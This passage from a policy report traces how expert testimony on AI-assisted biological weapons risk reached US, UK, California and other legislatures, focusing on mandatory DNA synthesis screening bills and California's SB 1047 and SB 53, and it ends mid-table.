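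The overlap with the Insight Forums makes it easy to count one line of advice twice. Young co-hosted the forum at which Titus spoke, then helped write a roadmap that referred Congress to the commission they both sat on. The commission publicly welcomed the roadmap in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan Driving US Innovation*. None of this is improper, since it makes sense to send a technical question to a body that is studying it.

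*Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) focused on competition with China. It warned that the United States risked falling behind and called for at least $15 billion of federal spending on biotechnology over five years. Safety received less attention, though the report did ask Congress to have the executive branch promote safe and secure research. This emphasis reflects the commission's mandate, which covered all of biotechnology. Legislators would have needed another source to learn how much a chatbot helps a novice.

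The report did give other legislators recommendations to follow up. The Republican leaders of the House Science Committee and its investigations subcommittee later wrote to the energy department and the two main federal research funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They asked whether the agencies had carried out the commission's recommendations and what gaps or emerging threats remained. Nobody could have sent a similar letter about an Insight Forum discussion, because no agency could know what the participants had concluded.

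#### The California working group

Governor Gavin Newsom, not the California legislature, convened this group. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and announced that outside experts would help the state find a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

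*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, that whistleblowers have legal protection and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. The group took no position on particular legislation. Its recommendations are more persuasive than they would have been from supporters of the vetoed bill, because Li had publicly criticised that bill and Newsom had just vetoed it when he chose the group.

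The researchers relied on published studies and on the history of other industries. They used tobacco as one example because the companies knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public did. The comparison with AI misuse is sensible because AI developers also hold much of the evidence, though they have published far more about the dangers of their products than tobacco companies did.

The group was more direct about weapons than the House task force had been six months earlier. Its final report stated that evidence of AI models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from novices had grown since the March 2025 draft. The tests available at the time supported this, as models were rapidly improving on specialist questions. The claim would have needed more careful wording after the results of the Active Site trial appeared in February 2026.

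The group published its draft on 18 March and took comments until 8 April. Anyone could respond, as with a British inquiry, and critics could address specific wording in the draft. Anyone can also compare the draft with the final version to look for the effect of the comments. State legislators used the report that same year in drafting a law on frontier AI, so in this case a researcher can trace the advice from draft to statute.

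## Parliamentary inquiries in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

Each stage of a British parliamentary inquiry normally produces a public document, so anyone can trace expert advice from the witness to the minister's answer. One of the most useful examples for AI misuse is the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into engineering biology, the design of organisms and molecules to make useful products, which began in April 2024. Committee members asked two biosecurity specialists how much AI was adding to biological risks and what the government should do.

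The inquiry was mainly about economic growth, and the committee wanted to know why British biotechnology companies so often move abroad once they succeed. It heard about 30 witnesses in person and published 53 written submissions, according to a Lords debate republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved for a general election on 30 May 2024, and it resumed the inquiry after the new Parliament reappointed it at the end of July.

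### What Millett and Rose told the Lords

Piers Millett and Sophie Rose gave evidence together to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Millett had spent much of his career at the United Nations working on the Biological Weapons Convention, and ran an organisation that was about to release a free tool for screening DNA orders. Rose advised on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and had earlier worked at the same Johns Hopkins centre as Tom Inglesby and Jassi Pannu, who testified to Congress.

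Viscount Stansgate asked how plausible it was that someone outside a government could engineer a biological weapon, and how much AI would help. Rose answered that it depended on the person. She said that altering a known pathogen to evade immunity is very sophisticated work, and that she would not expect someone with an undergraduate biology degree to manage it. She added that RAND and OpenAI had tested whether AI helped people plan an attack and had found little benefit.

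She then described a kind of laboratory help that those studies had not measured. A beginner whose cells won't grow usually asks a more experienced colleague what went wrong, and many people with nobody to ask get stuck at this point. She predicted that a chatbot could take the colleague's place, especially once it could read photographs of the results. Two years later, the Active Site trial tested something close to this prediction, with inconclusive results.

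Rose thought it was too early to regulate AI models on these grounds. She wanted the government to build up its own expertise, through what was then called the AI Safety Institute, and to keep testing what models added beyond what was already on the internet. She also explained that chatbot safeguards are hard to design because an attacker's questions can sound like a doctoral student's for a long time.

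Lord Drayson asked how Britain could constrain the foreign companies behind the leading models. Neither witness answered directly. Rose talked about how difficult it is to recognise dangerous questions, and Millett said that the technology was still ahead of regulation. Drayson's question was probably the hardest of the session for a British committee, since a recommendation to control AI models is of limited use if the government cannot enforce it.

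Physical DNA is easier for a national government to control. Millett argued that someone who has designed a dangerous organism on a computer still has to physically make it, which gives the authorities a chance to intervene. Alexander Titus had made a similar argument to US senators.

#### The difficulties with compulsory screening

Both witnesses wanted gene synthesis screening to be mandatory. Rose said DNA companies had told her think tank they would welcome a mandate. It would stop careless rivals from undercutting them, as Pannu later told Congress, and customers would complain less about intrusive questions if the law required the questions.

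But a law would have to define what companies should look for, and Rose said there was no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer. The White House had published a framework the day before. It initially defined a sequence of concern as one that matched an official list of dangerous agents, or an export control list if the order came from abroad. The definition was supposed to widen by October 2026 to include sequences known to make an organism more toxic, more infectious or better at causing disease.

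The wider definition matters for AI because a list works best on known sequences. If AI redesigns a toxin so that its genetic code looks unfamiliar but its effect is the same, a company that checks only for close matches may let the order through. Screening by function could catch it, but Rose said this was still technically difficult.

Millett pointed out that only a few companies make DNA in Britain, so requiring them alone to screen orders would achieve little. He thought it more relevant to require researchers to buy from companies that screen, perhaps as a condition of public funding. This resembles Inglesby's proposal for American buyers, but the argument for it is stronger in Britain, which relies heavily on American and Chinese suppliers and can regulate its own laboratories more easily than foreign companies.

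He also suggested using access to the British market as an incentive. A foreign company that wanted to sell an engineering biology product in Britain would have to show that it had used screened DNA in its research. The idea is clever, but it would mainly affect companies with something to sell, not terrorists, who don't need product approval.

### What the committee used

The committee published its report, *Don't fail to scale*, on 14 January 2025. Nine of its 276 paragraphs covered synthetic DNA screening. The committee's recommendations followed the two witnesses closely on DNA but much less so on AI.

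| What the witnesses wanted | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| A legal requirement to screen (both), and a requirement for researchers to use companies that do (Millett) | Work with other countries towards mandatory screening for anyone who makes or orders synthetic DNA in the UK |
| Public guidance on good screening as a first step (Rose) | Nothing further, because the government had published guidance in October 2024 |
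| A more detailed international standard for screening (Millett) | Work with international partners to standardise screening |
| Export controls that cover genetic parts and databases of dangerous sequences as well as whole organisms (Millett) | Pursue export controls and treaties to make screening global |
| Milestones and deadlines for the national biosecurity strategy (both) | Publish an update on every outcome in the strategy by June 2025 |
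| Government experts who regularly test what AI models can do in biology (Rose) | No recommendation in the chapter on biosecurity |
| A process for reporting ways to misuse a biological tool (Millett) | No recommendation in the chapter on biosecurity |

The committee quoted Millett's remark that AI was making biology quicker, cheaper and easier to use for good or harm. The biosecurity chapter left out the RAND and OpenAI results and Rose's view that regulating AI models would be premature. The committee concluded that "bad actors" could plausibly use engineering biology to produce or enhance pathogens, but did not repeat her point about how much skill this takes. The conclusion is defensible, but simpler than the evidence the committee heard.

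These omissions didn't weaken the case for screening, which is useful against a skilled attacker whether or not they use a chatbot. They matter more to readers who want advice on AI itself from the report, because they would learn only that AI speeds things up.

In the committee's nine paragraphs on screening, almost all the witness evidence comes from two specialists, Rose and Millett, apart from a written submission by the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics research centre. Although many other people responded to the open call for evidence, these two largely determined what the Lords recommended on screening.

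### How the government answered

The official record of the UK government's *Government response to Don't fail to scale* (2025) is dated 17 March 2025, about two months after the report. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Will the UK government implement recommendations for the engineering biology sector?* (2025), the government welcomed most of the recommendations from the committee and a separate advisory council, and promised a campaign to raise public awareness of biological risks.

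The government's answer on compulsory screening was much less definite. Baroness Young, a member of the committee, raised it in the last 20 seconds of her speech in the debate on 28 April. She said that guidance was not enough and that the government had promised to consider a legal requirement, and she asked when it would decide (Parallel Parliament, *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that an advisory panel had issued guidance and would consider what else to do, but he gave no date.

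That panel was called the Biosecurity Leadership Council until January 2025, and Millett and Rose had both told the Lords that they sat on it. So the committee had taken advice from two of the government's own advisers, and the minister referred the question to the panel on which they had served. The committee's work could still serve a purpose, because a parliamentary committee can put advice on the public record and make a minister respond to it, whereas advisers inside government usually cannot.

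The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* was voluntary and covered both suppliers and buyers. It asked for records of worrying orders to be kept for at least three years. In it, the government named AI among the developments that might increase the risks of engineering biology. However, in a policy paper on the governance of engineering biology, the government said that wider access to synthetic DNA might bring "a small increase" in biosecurity risk, and gave this as its reason for publishing the guidance.

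If the government really believed that the increase was small, a voluntary scheme was a reasonable response. The weakness is that the companies most likely to ignore guidance are also the ones that a would-be attacker would choose. High average compliance could therefore coexist with very little protection. To judge the scheme, ministers needed to know which suppliers were not screening, and DSIT and RAND Europe did survey users about how it was working. (DSIT was the science department.)

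In December 2025 Rose's think tank published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in Britain. A member of the Lords asked what the government thought of it, and Vallance replied in February 2026 that officials had invited the think tank to present the work and were still monitoring use of the voluntary guidance. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), did not mention legislation.

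Six months later, more than two years after Millett and Rose gave evidence, the position seemed to be changing. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require screening, so laboratories would have to establish that their customers were legitimate.

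### Did the committee influence the policy?

The political scientists Meghan Benton and Meg Russell made the best-known attempt to measure the influence of British committees, studying seven House of Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010. They coded each recommendation by how much change the committee wanted, checked whether the government accepted it in its reply, and then looked for evidence that the government had carried it out. They also interviewed people involved in the committees' work.

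Governments accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and eventually implemented a similar share. About a third of the recommendations that asked for a significant change of policy succeeded. This is a better record than one might expect from committees that cannot compel the government to act, though the study covers only the Commons and ends before the House began electing committee chairs in 2010.

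The count needs careful interpretation, as Benton and Russell recognised. A committee can raise its score by asking for things that the government already plans to do. Suppose that one committee makes ten recommendations, eight of them to continue existing programmes, and the government accepts those eight. Another makes two demands for new laws and wins one. The first committee has an acceptance rate of 80% and the second has 50%, but only the second may have changed anything. (These numbers are invented.)

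The Lords inquiry contains both kinds of recommendation. The committee asked the government to commit to key measures in the national biosecurity strategy, which would be easy for ministers to accept because the previous government had already written it. Mandatory screening was a much harder request, and the promise to "consider" it could count as acceptance, rejection or neither. A researcher who stopped counting in February 2026 would record the screening recommendation as not implemented, but that would change if Parliament passed a screening law in 2027.

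Even then, officials may have written the 2024 guidance for other reasons, without any help from the Lords committee. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had run a workshop for the science department on screening in October 2023, six months before Rose testified. In its 2023 biosecurity strategy, the government had also promised to prevent the misuse of engineering biology.

Counting accepted recommendations can also underestimate a committee's influence. Benton and Russell found that committees affect policy by bringing evidence together, drawing attention to neglected subjects and making officials think about how they would defend a decision in public. Vallance had to explain more than once why screening was still voluntary, which probably made the subject harder to forget.

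#### Who gets to speak

Influence is only desirable if the committee hears the right people. Marc Geddes, another political scientist, recorded who gave oral evidence to Commons committees in the 2013–14 session. Of the more than 3,000 witnesses, about three-quarters were men, and people based in London were heavily represented. Open calls for written evidence therefore don't guarantee a broad range of oral witnesses.

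Geddes's figures cover the whole system, so they don't show whether a particular panel was balanced. On weapons, a committee may reasonably prefer two people with the right experience to a more representative group without it. For this subject, it would be more useful to check whether the witnesses were independent of each other and of the government. Millett and Rose had different careers, but they sat on the same government council and were both already working on screening. The Lords could have added a DNA supplier or a biologist who thought the danger exaggerated.

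### Committees that studied AI itself

Two other parliamentary committees examined AI directly and reached conclusions that look hard to reconcile. In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the government to focus less on distant catastrophes and more on immediate risks and economic opportunities. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill.

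#### The 2024 report on language models

The Communications and Digital Committee considered catastrophic risks from biological and chemical weapons, attacks on essential services, and AI that escapes human control. As a rough guide, it treated an event as catastrophic if it killed more than 1,000 people or caused more than £10 billion of damage. The committee judged such an event unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, partly because nobody yet knew what the next models could do.

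The committee thought the most immediate security danger was that AI would make it easier and cheaper to commit existing crimes such as fraud, cyberattacks and the production of child abuse images. This was sensible given the evidence at the time, since those crimes already had victims and studies had found that AI gave little help with biological attacks.

The three-year forecast runs until February 2027. Like Dario Amodei's forecast to the US Senate, it has a date, but it also has a threshold, which makes it easier to check. However, three years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the danger was low.

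Although the committee was comparatively unworried about catastrophe, it also called for new rules requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, because the tests could detect if the situation had changed.

#### The human rights committee's two professors

On 17 December 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Pannu testified to the US House of Representatives about AI and biology on the same day.

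Sir Desmond Swayne asked the professors to rate, from one to ten, how worried they were about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, but told the members not to let the five discourage them from "listening to the 11s".

The committee can learn little from the scores, although they seem to show a deep disagreement. Neither professor had to say what probability a five represented, or how much of his score reflected the likelihood of disaster rather than its severity. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance might reasonably choose either number.

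They differed more clearly over what to do. Yampolskiy wanted governments to treat advanced AI like weapons of mass destruction, with bans and international monitoring. Mollick preferred fast responses to harms as they appear, because nobody can predict all the effects of such a widely used technology. He also admitted he was no expert on regulation.

Mollick's approach works well for a harm that starts small, such as students cheating, but it is much weaker against a biological attack, when the first clear evidence of harm could be an epidemic. Yampolskiy suggested that companies could safely build narrower systems, for example by training them only on DNA data for biological problems. That could reduce the chance of losing control of a general AI system, but it can also encourage specialised biological models, which Pannu was warning Congress might help someone design a worse pathogen.

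Lord Alton, the committee's chair, mentioned AI-designed pathogens in his opening remarks, but the discussion of the gravest dangers was about superintelligence. A witness like Rose could have brought the discussion back to what people can do with AI today.

Mollick gave the members a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including reassuring ones. In 2022, he said, leading forecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. The specialists who predicted the results of the Active Site trial made the opposite error, expecting AI to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. The two cases suggest that people have underestimated how well models will do on tests and overestimated how easily beginners will turn that ability into laboratory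 results, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

#### Why the conclusions differed

The committees asked different questions. The Communications and Digital Committee asked how Britain should respond to language models over the next few years, so it had to weigh the risk of catastrophe against fraud, copyright and lost investment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether the law protects people's rights, and a bill is a natural response to a gap in the law. The Science and Technology Committee found a specific weakness in the supply of DNA while studying an industry.

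The evidence of uplift also grew stronger between the reports, so a committee that read it the same way would probably have been more worried in September 2026 than in early 2024.

Some recommendations did not depend on resolving the experts' disputes. Yampolskiy and Mollick gave very different scores for superintelligence, but both said technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to support legislation, whether the right score is five or eleven. The Lords could also recommend DNA screening even though Rose thought AI's contribution to the danger was still uncertain.

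A wide-ranging AI bill is a much larger step than a screening rule, so the case for it should depend more on the details. Agreeing that companies need some outside control does not settle which models to cover, what tests to require or who should enforce them. The disagreement between the two professors matters a great deal on these questions.

### The dispute over access to the AI Security Institute

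The British government has its own experts who could help committees settle some of these questions. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test advanced models, including whether they could help someone carry out biological or cyber attacks. In September 2026, a Commons committee complained that it was struggling to arrange a meeting with them.

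The Business and Trade Committee was studying AI and the future of the workforce. Its *Oral evidence* (2026) from the first session shows why the Institute's knowledge would have been useful. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told members on 14 April that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". Anthropic had just said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and she compared this with OpenAI's similar warning about a much weaker model in 2019. She accepted that the companies were being careful to some extent but thought they were also advertising.

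Hall had a point about the companies' motives. But the false alarm of 2019 is very weak evidence about a model built seven years later, and the members could not tell from her testimony whether this warning was justified. To find out, they needed someone who had tested the model and did not work for the company that sells it.

She named Britain's Institute as the body best placed to do such work and called it the best of its kind in the world. She also said that companies could release anything to the public and that nobody tested it first. This was an overstatement, because the companies and the Institute both tested models before release, though no British law required them to.

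In July, the committee asked the Institute for a meeting. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The Institute had since offered a date, but it fell during the party conference break, when members would be unavailable. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) called the evidence central to finishing the inquiry and asked for a reply by 15 September. He sent a copy to the minister for AI.

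The letter gives only one side of the dispute and does not show that the Institute refused to meet anyone. Much of the delay fell in the summer, and offering an unsuitable date may have been a mistake. The inquiry was also about jobs, so there is no reason to think the Institute was hiding results about weapons.

Still, the episode shows a weakness in Parliament's position. The Institute is part of the government, and under long-standing Cabinet Office guidance, civil servants who give evidence to committees do so on behalf of their ministers. A committee has little chance of forcing a reluctant department to cooperate quickly, so it depends on the goodwill of the people whose policy it is examining.

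The Lords had easier access to government witnesses in 2024, when the government's chief scientific adviser, a senior official from the UK Health Security Agency and the science minister all spoke to their engineering biology inquiry. Inquiries can therefore draw on state expertise, but their access varies. This is a poor arrangement for inquiries into AI misuse, because the Institute may know things that no independent academic can find out.

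Rose had advised the government to build its own capacity to test AI, and the Institute is the result she hoped for, but expertise inside government does not automatically help Parliament. A standing agreement could solve much of this problem, for example by guaranteeing committees a technical briefing within a set number of sitting weeks. Members would also need to hear from outsiders, because a government tester may be reluctant to criticise ministers or the companies that give it access to their models.

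### Canada, Australia and the European Parliament

Expert witnesses on AI in the Canadian House of Commons could criticise the text of a bill, which the British witnesses could not. The industry committee was examining the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill on privacy, when it heard from Yoshua Bengio in early 2024. He told the members that regulation was going in the right direction but too slowly. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

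Australian parliamentarians questioned OpenAI at a hearing in October 2026. One advantage of questioning a developer about misuse is that legislators can ask about the company's own unpublished tests, whereas Millett and Rose could only tell the Lords about tests that other people had published.

Committees of the European Parliament have more direct power than British select committees because they can amend legislation. The committees responsible for the internal market and for civil liberties led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. The final text of 2024 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, including that they could make weapons easier to develop. But the Parliament had to negotiate that text with the governments of the member states, in talks that also involved the European Commission, so a concern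 that a witness raised at a hearing may have entered the Act by another route.

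## From expert advice to bills and statutes

A law can match a witness's advice because the witness persuaded the legislators, or because both took the idea from somebody else. Process tracing is a method for telling these apart. A researcher collects the documents that lie between the advice and the law, such as drafts, letters and sponsors' statements, and asks whether they would look any different if the witness had never spoken. Four questions cover most of the work:

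1. Did the proposal exist before the testimony?
2. Does the text follow the advice in details that nobody else had suggested?
3. Do the sponsors credit the advice?
4. What else could explain the result?

If a proposal was made before a witness testified, the witness did not invent it, though testimony can still keep legislators interested in an old idea or change its details. A match between testimony and a bill's text is strong evidence of influence only if the shared material is unusual. Dozens of people have asked for DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers, so a bill with that requirement could have come from any of them. Sponsors' statements about where they got a proposal help, but a sponsor may cite a respected commission and leave out the lobbyist who supplied the draft.

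Mandatory gene synthesis screening is a good case for the full test, because witnesses who disagreed about AI kept asking Congress for it.

### Twenty years of asking for screening

In June 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies check every order for synthetic DNA against known dangerous pathogens. He also suggested a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other companies and alert the police to suspicious ones. Two years earlier, scientists had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history by RAND researchers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

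Congress passed a much narrower law that December. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and defined the virus to include any with at least 85% of its gene sequence. That arguably covered the harmless relative that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accessories to a felony, and in 2006 seven of them formed a consortium, partly to lobby for better-written rules.

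A federal advisory board recommended most of today's proposals in December 2006. It wanted the government to mandate common standards for checking orders and customers, and to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that complied. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, because it was easier to update and needed no regulator.

The link between biosecurity and AI also predates the hearings. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. ChatGPT appeared a month later. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced a gene synthesis bill on 18 July 2023, and Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act on 21 July. Both bills came before Dario Amodei's testimony about AI and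 biological weapons on 25 July.

So none of the witnesses from 2023 onwards gave Congress the idea or its best-known number, the 50-base-pair threshold for screening DNA. Epstein and colleagues report that when the health department collected comments in 2020, respondents broadly agreed that the threshold should fall from 200 base pairs to between 40 and 50. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott's written statement suggested screening DNA longer than 50 base pairs, and the federal policy of November 2026 applies from 50 upwards.

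### The federal policy

In April 2024, President Biden's administration issued a framework that made the voluntary guidance a condition of federal research funding. Researchers would have to buy DNA from companies that screened pieces 200 units or longer, and the threshold would fall to 50 in October 2026. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework. In May 2025 he signed his own order, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

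Replacing the framework took 18 months. According to the political news service Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service still could not determine in July 2026 whether the framework had a successor. Members of Congress therefore could not learn from their own researchers what rules applied to dangerous DNA.

The policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers that want federally funded customers must check every order of 50 units or more with software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher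 who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

In December 2025, Jassi Pannu urged a House subcommittee to call for the policy's release. Her testimony came early enough to have influenced the release, but the president had ordered the policy seven months before she spoke, and it did not appear for almost a year afterwards. The executive order is the better explanation, unless a letter from the subcommittee or an official's account emerges that connects the release with the hearing.

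The policy also omits the universal rule that she and the other witnesses most wanted. It binds only recipients of federal life-science funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Presidents can revise the policy, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funding.

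Biologists interviewed by the journal *Science* raised further problems, as relayed in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can make a dangerous pathogen without ordering its DNA. Both still thought screening worthwhile, as did Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress.

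### The open letter of June 2026

In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined biosecurity specialists and others in asking Congress to require screening of orders for DNA and RNA and the equipment that makes them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the signatories as coming from both the right and the left.

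In the letter, the AI executives asked Congress to regulate another industry. ChinaTalk notes that screening costs AI developers little, since companies that make DNA do most of the work. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of the executives' sincerity than a request for strict rules on their own models would have been.

The DNA companies that signed had more to lose. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. But a law would also protect these companies from being undercut by competitors that don't screen, as witnesses in Washington and London had pointed out.

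The letter did not produce the main Senate bill, which was already more than four months old. Williams (2026), in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, mentions that bill as existing progress towards what the signatories wanted. The letter may have helped to produce a House bill that followed on 31 August, but the dates alone are weak evidence.

### The bills before Congress

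The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would create the duty that the letter asked for. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records a House bill of 31 August that also concerns DNA synthesis security. This is probably the narrower House counterpart to S. 3741 from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk mentions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), or H.R. 3029, is much milder. Its supporters brought it to the floor in July 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, describes a bill with the same content that reached the Senate on 21 July.

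| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Tom Cotton (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines check orders and customers | In the Senate Commerce Committee since January |
| H.R. 10197 | Probably August Pfluger (Republican) and Chrissy Houlahan (Democrat) | Improve the security of DNA synthesis, with a narrower scope than S. 3741 | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since August |
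| H.R. 3029 | Andrea Salinas (Democrat), Rich McCormick (Republican) | Have NIST develop voluntary standards with industry and researchers, for $5 million a year | Through the House; in the Senate Commerce Committee since July |

Only one of the three bills has passed a chamber, and it requires nothing of DNA companies. In a summary of House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, supporters say the bill would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards are still useful because a mandate would need them, but almost every witness had asked for more than standards.

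The Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on AI and biosecurity on 16 November 2026. Its analysts quoted the open letter's central demand and listed acting on it as an option for Congress. They cited three other bills, on biological data, AI standards and threat assessments, as examples of legislation. They did not mention that two committees already had bills on the letter's subject, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

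All three bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first.

### Whose advice is in S. 3741?

The U.S. Senate bill contains provisions similar to those several experts proposed. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write the rules, and Pannu had named Commerce as one possible lead agency. The rules would apply to anyone who sells DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. On paper, this would keep Americans from turning to unregulated suppliers overseas, but collecting a fine from a foreign company may be difficult. The rules would not cover an American supplier that sold only to foreign customers.

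The bill would require people who receive federal funds to buy only from compliant suppliers, as the advisory board recommended in 2006. Auditors would send suppliers fake dangerous orders at random intervals to test whether they notice. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. The bill also includes a way for suppliers to detect an order split among them, one of the tasks Church assigned to his clearinghouse in 2004.

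Even this last match does not prove that the senators borrowed from Church. Split orders are an obvious weakness that specialists have discussed for years, and the second stage of Biden's framework would also have addressed them.

In the section of the bill that explains why Congress should act, the sponsors cite studies by the Government Accountability Office, the biotechnology commission and several administrations, but mention no hearing. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the bill, although it does refer to the growing ability to design new genetic sequences. Cotton's press release, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), emphasised American leadership as well as dangerous orders.

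The biotechnology commission probably deserves credit for part of the bill. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, write that its recommendation to reform federal oversight partly inspired the sponsors. That recommendation best fits the bill's 90-day review of which agencies oversee biological risks, which is separate from the screening duty. For the screening duty, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points to the Eshoo and Markey bill of 2023 and Trump's order of May 2025.

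That group is one of the rival explanations. Two of its staff and Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute published a report in favour of mandatory screening on 28 January 2026, the day before Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British estimate of £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent and expect a similar return in the United States. The timing suggests that they knew the bill was coming. Franz testified to a House subcommittee in September, so her advocacy for a bill came before her testimony.

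Campaigners plan beyond individual hearings. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes a strategy published in June with targets for 2030. One target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects to prevent pandemics. None of this is secret or improper, but it means that a senator could hear the same proposal from a witness, a lobbyist and a think tank that had worked on it together.

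Mehta and Hopkins prefer a broader explanation, based on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. COVID-19 had made people worry about pandemics, the technical methods had matured, and American intelligence agencies had begun to say openly that other countries had biological weapons programmes. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018, and 18 since 2022.

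The theory fits the timing, although the count gives a congressional letter the same weight as an executive order. Mehta and Hopkins also work at the Johns Hopkins centre that employs Pannu and Tom Inglesby, so they are not outside observers of this campaign. Europe provides a useful check on the theory, because officials there reached the same idea without needing testimony to the US Senate. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue.

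There is good evidence that experts shaped S. 3741 through commissions, earlier bills and organised advocacy, but little sign that the hearings on AI changed it. The hearings may yet help by persuading members who did not write the bill to vote for it, an effect that comparing texts could not detect.

Better scrutiny of the bill would also help its sponsors. The section on penalties refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, and the grace period provision cites the wrong place for the audits a supplier might fail. Staff can fix both errors in minutes, but if they remain, a company might use them to fight a fine. A hearing on a bill's text, rather than its purpose, gives people a reason to look for such mistakes.

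### California's second attempt

In California, the documents show a much more direct link between expert advice and the statute. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 in 2024 to cover AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire independent auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that its coverage was based on models' size and cost, so a smaller, specialised model could escape the rules even if it was just as dangerous.

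Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before Newsom's working group published its draft report. The early version included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, both of which had been in SB 1047. In July, the month after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill that September.

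| What the working group recommended | The vetoed SB 1047 | The enacted SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
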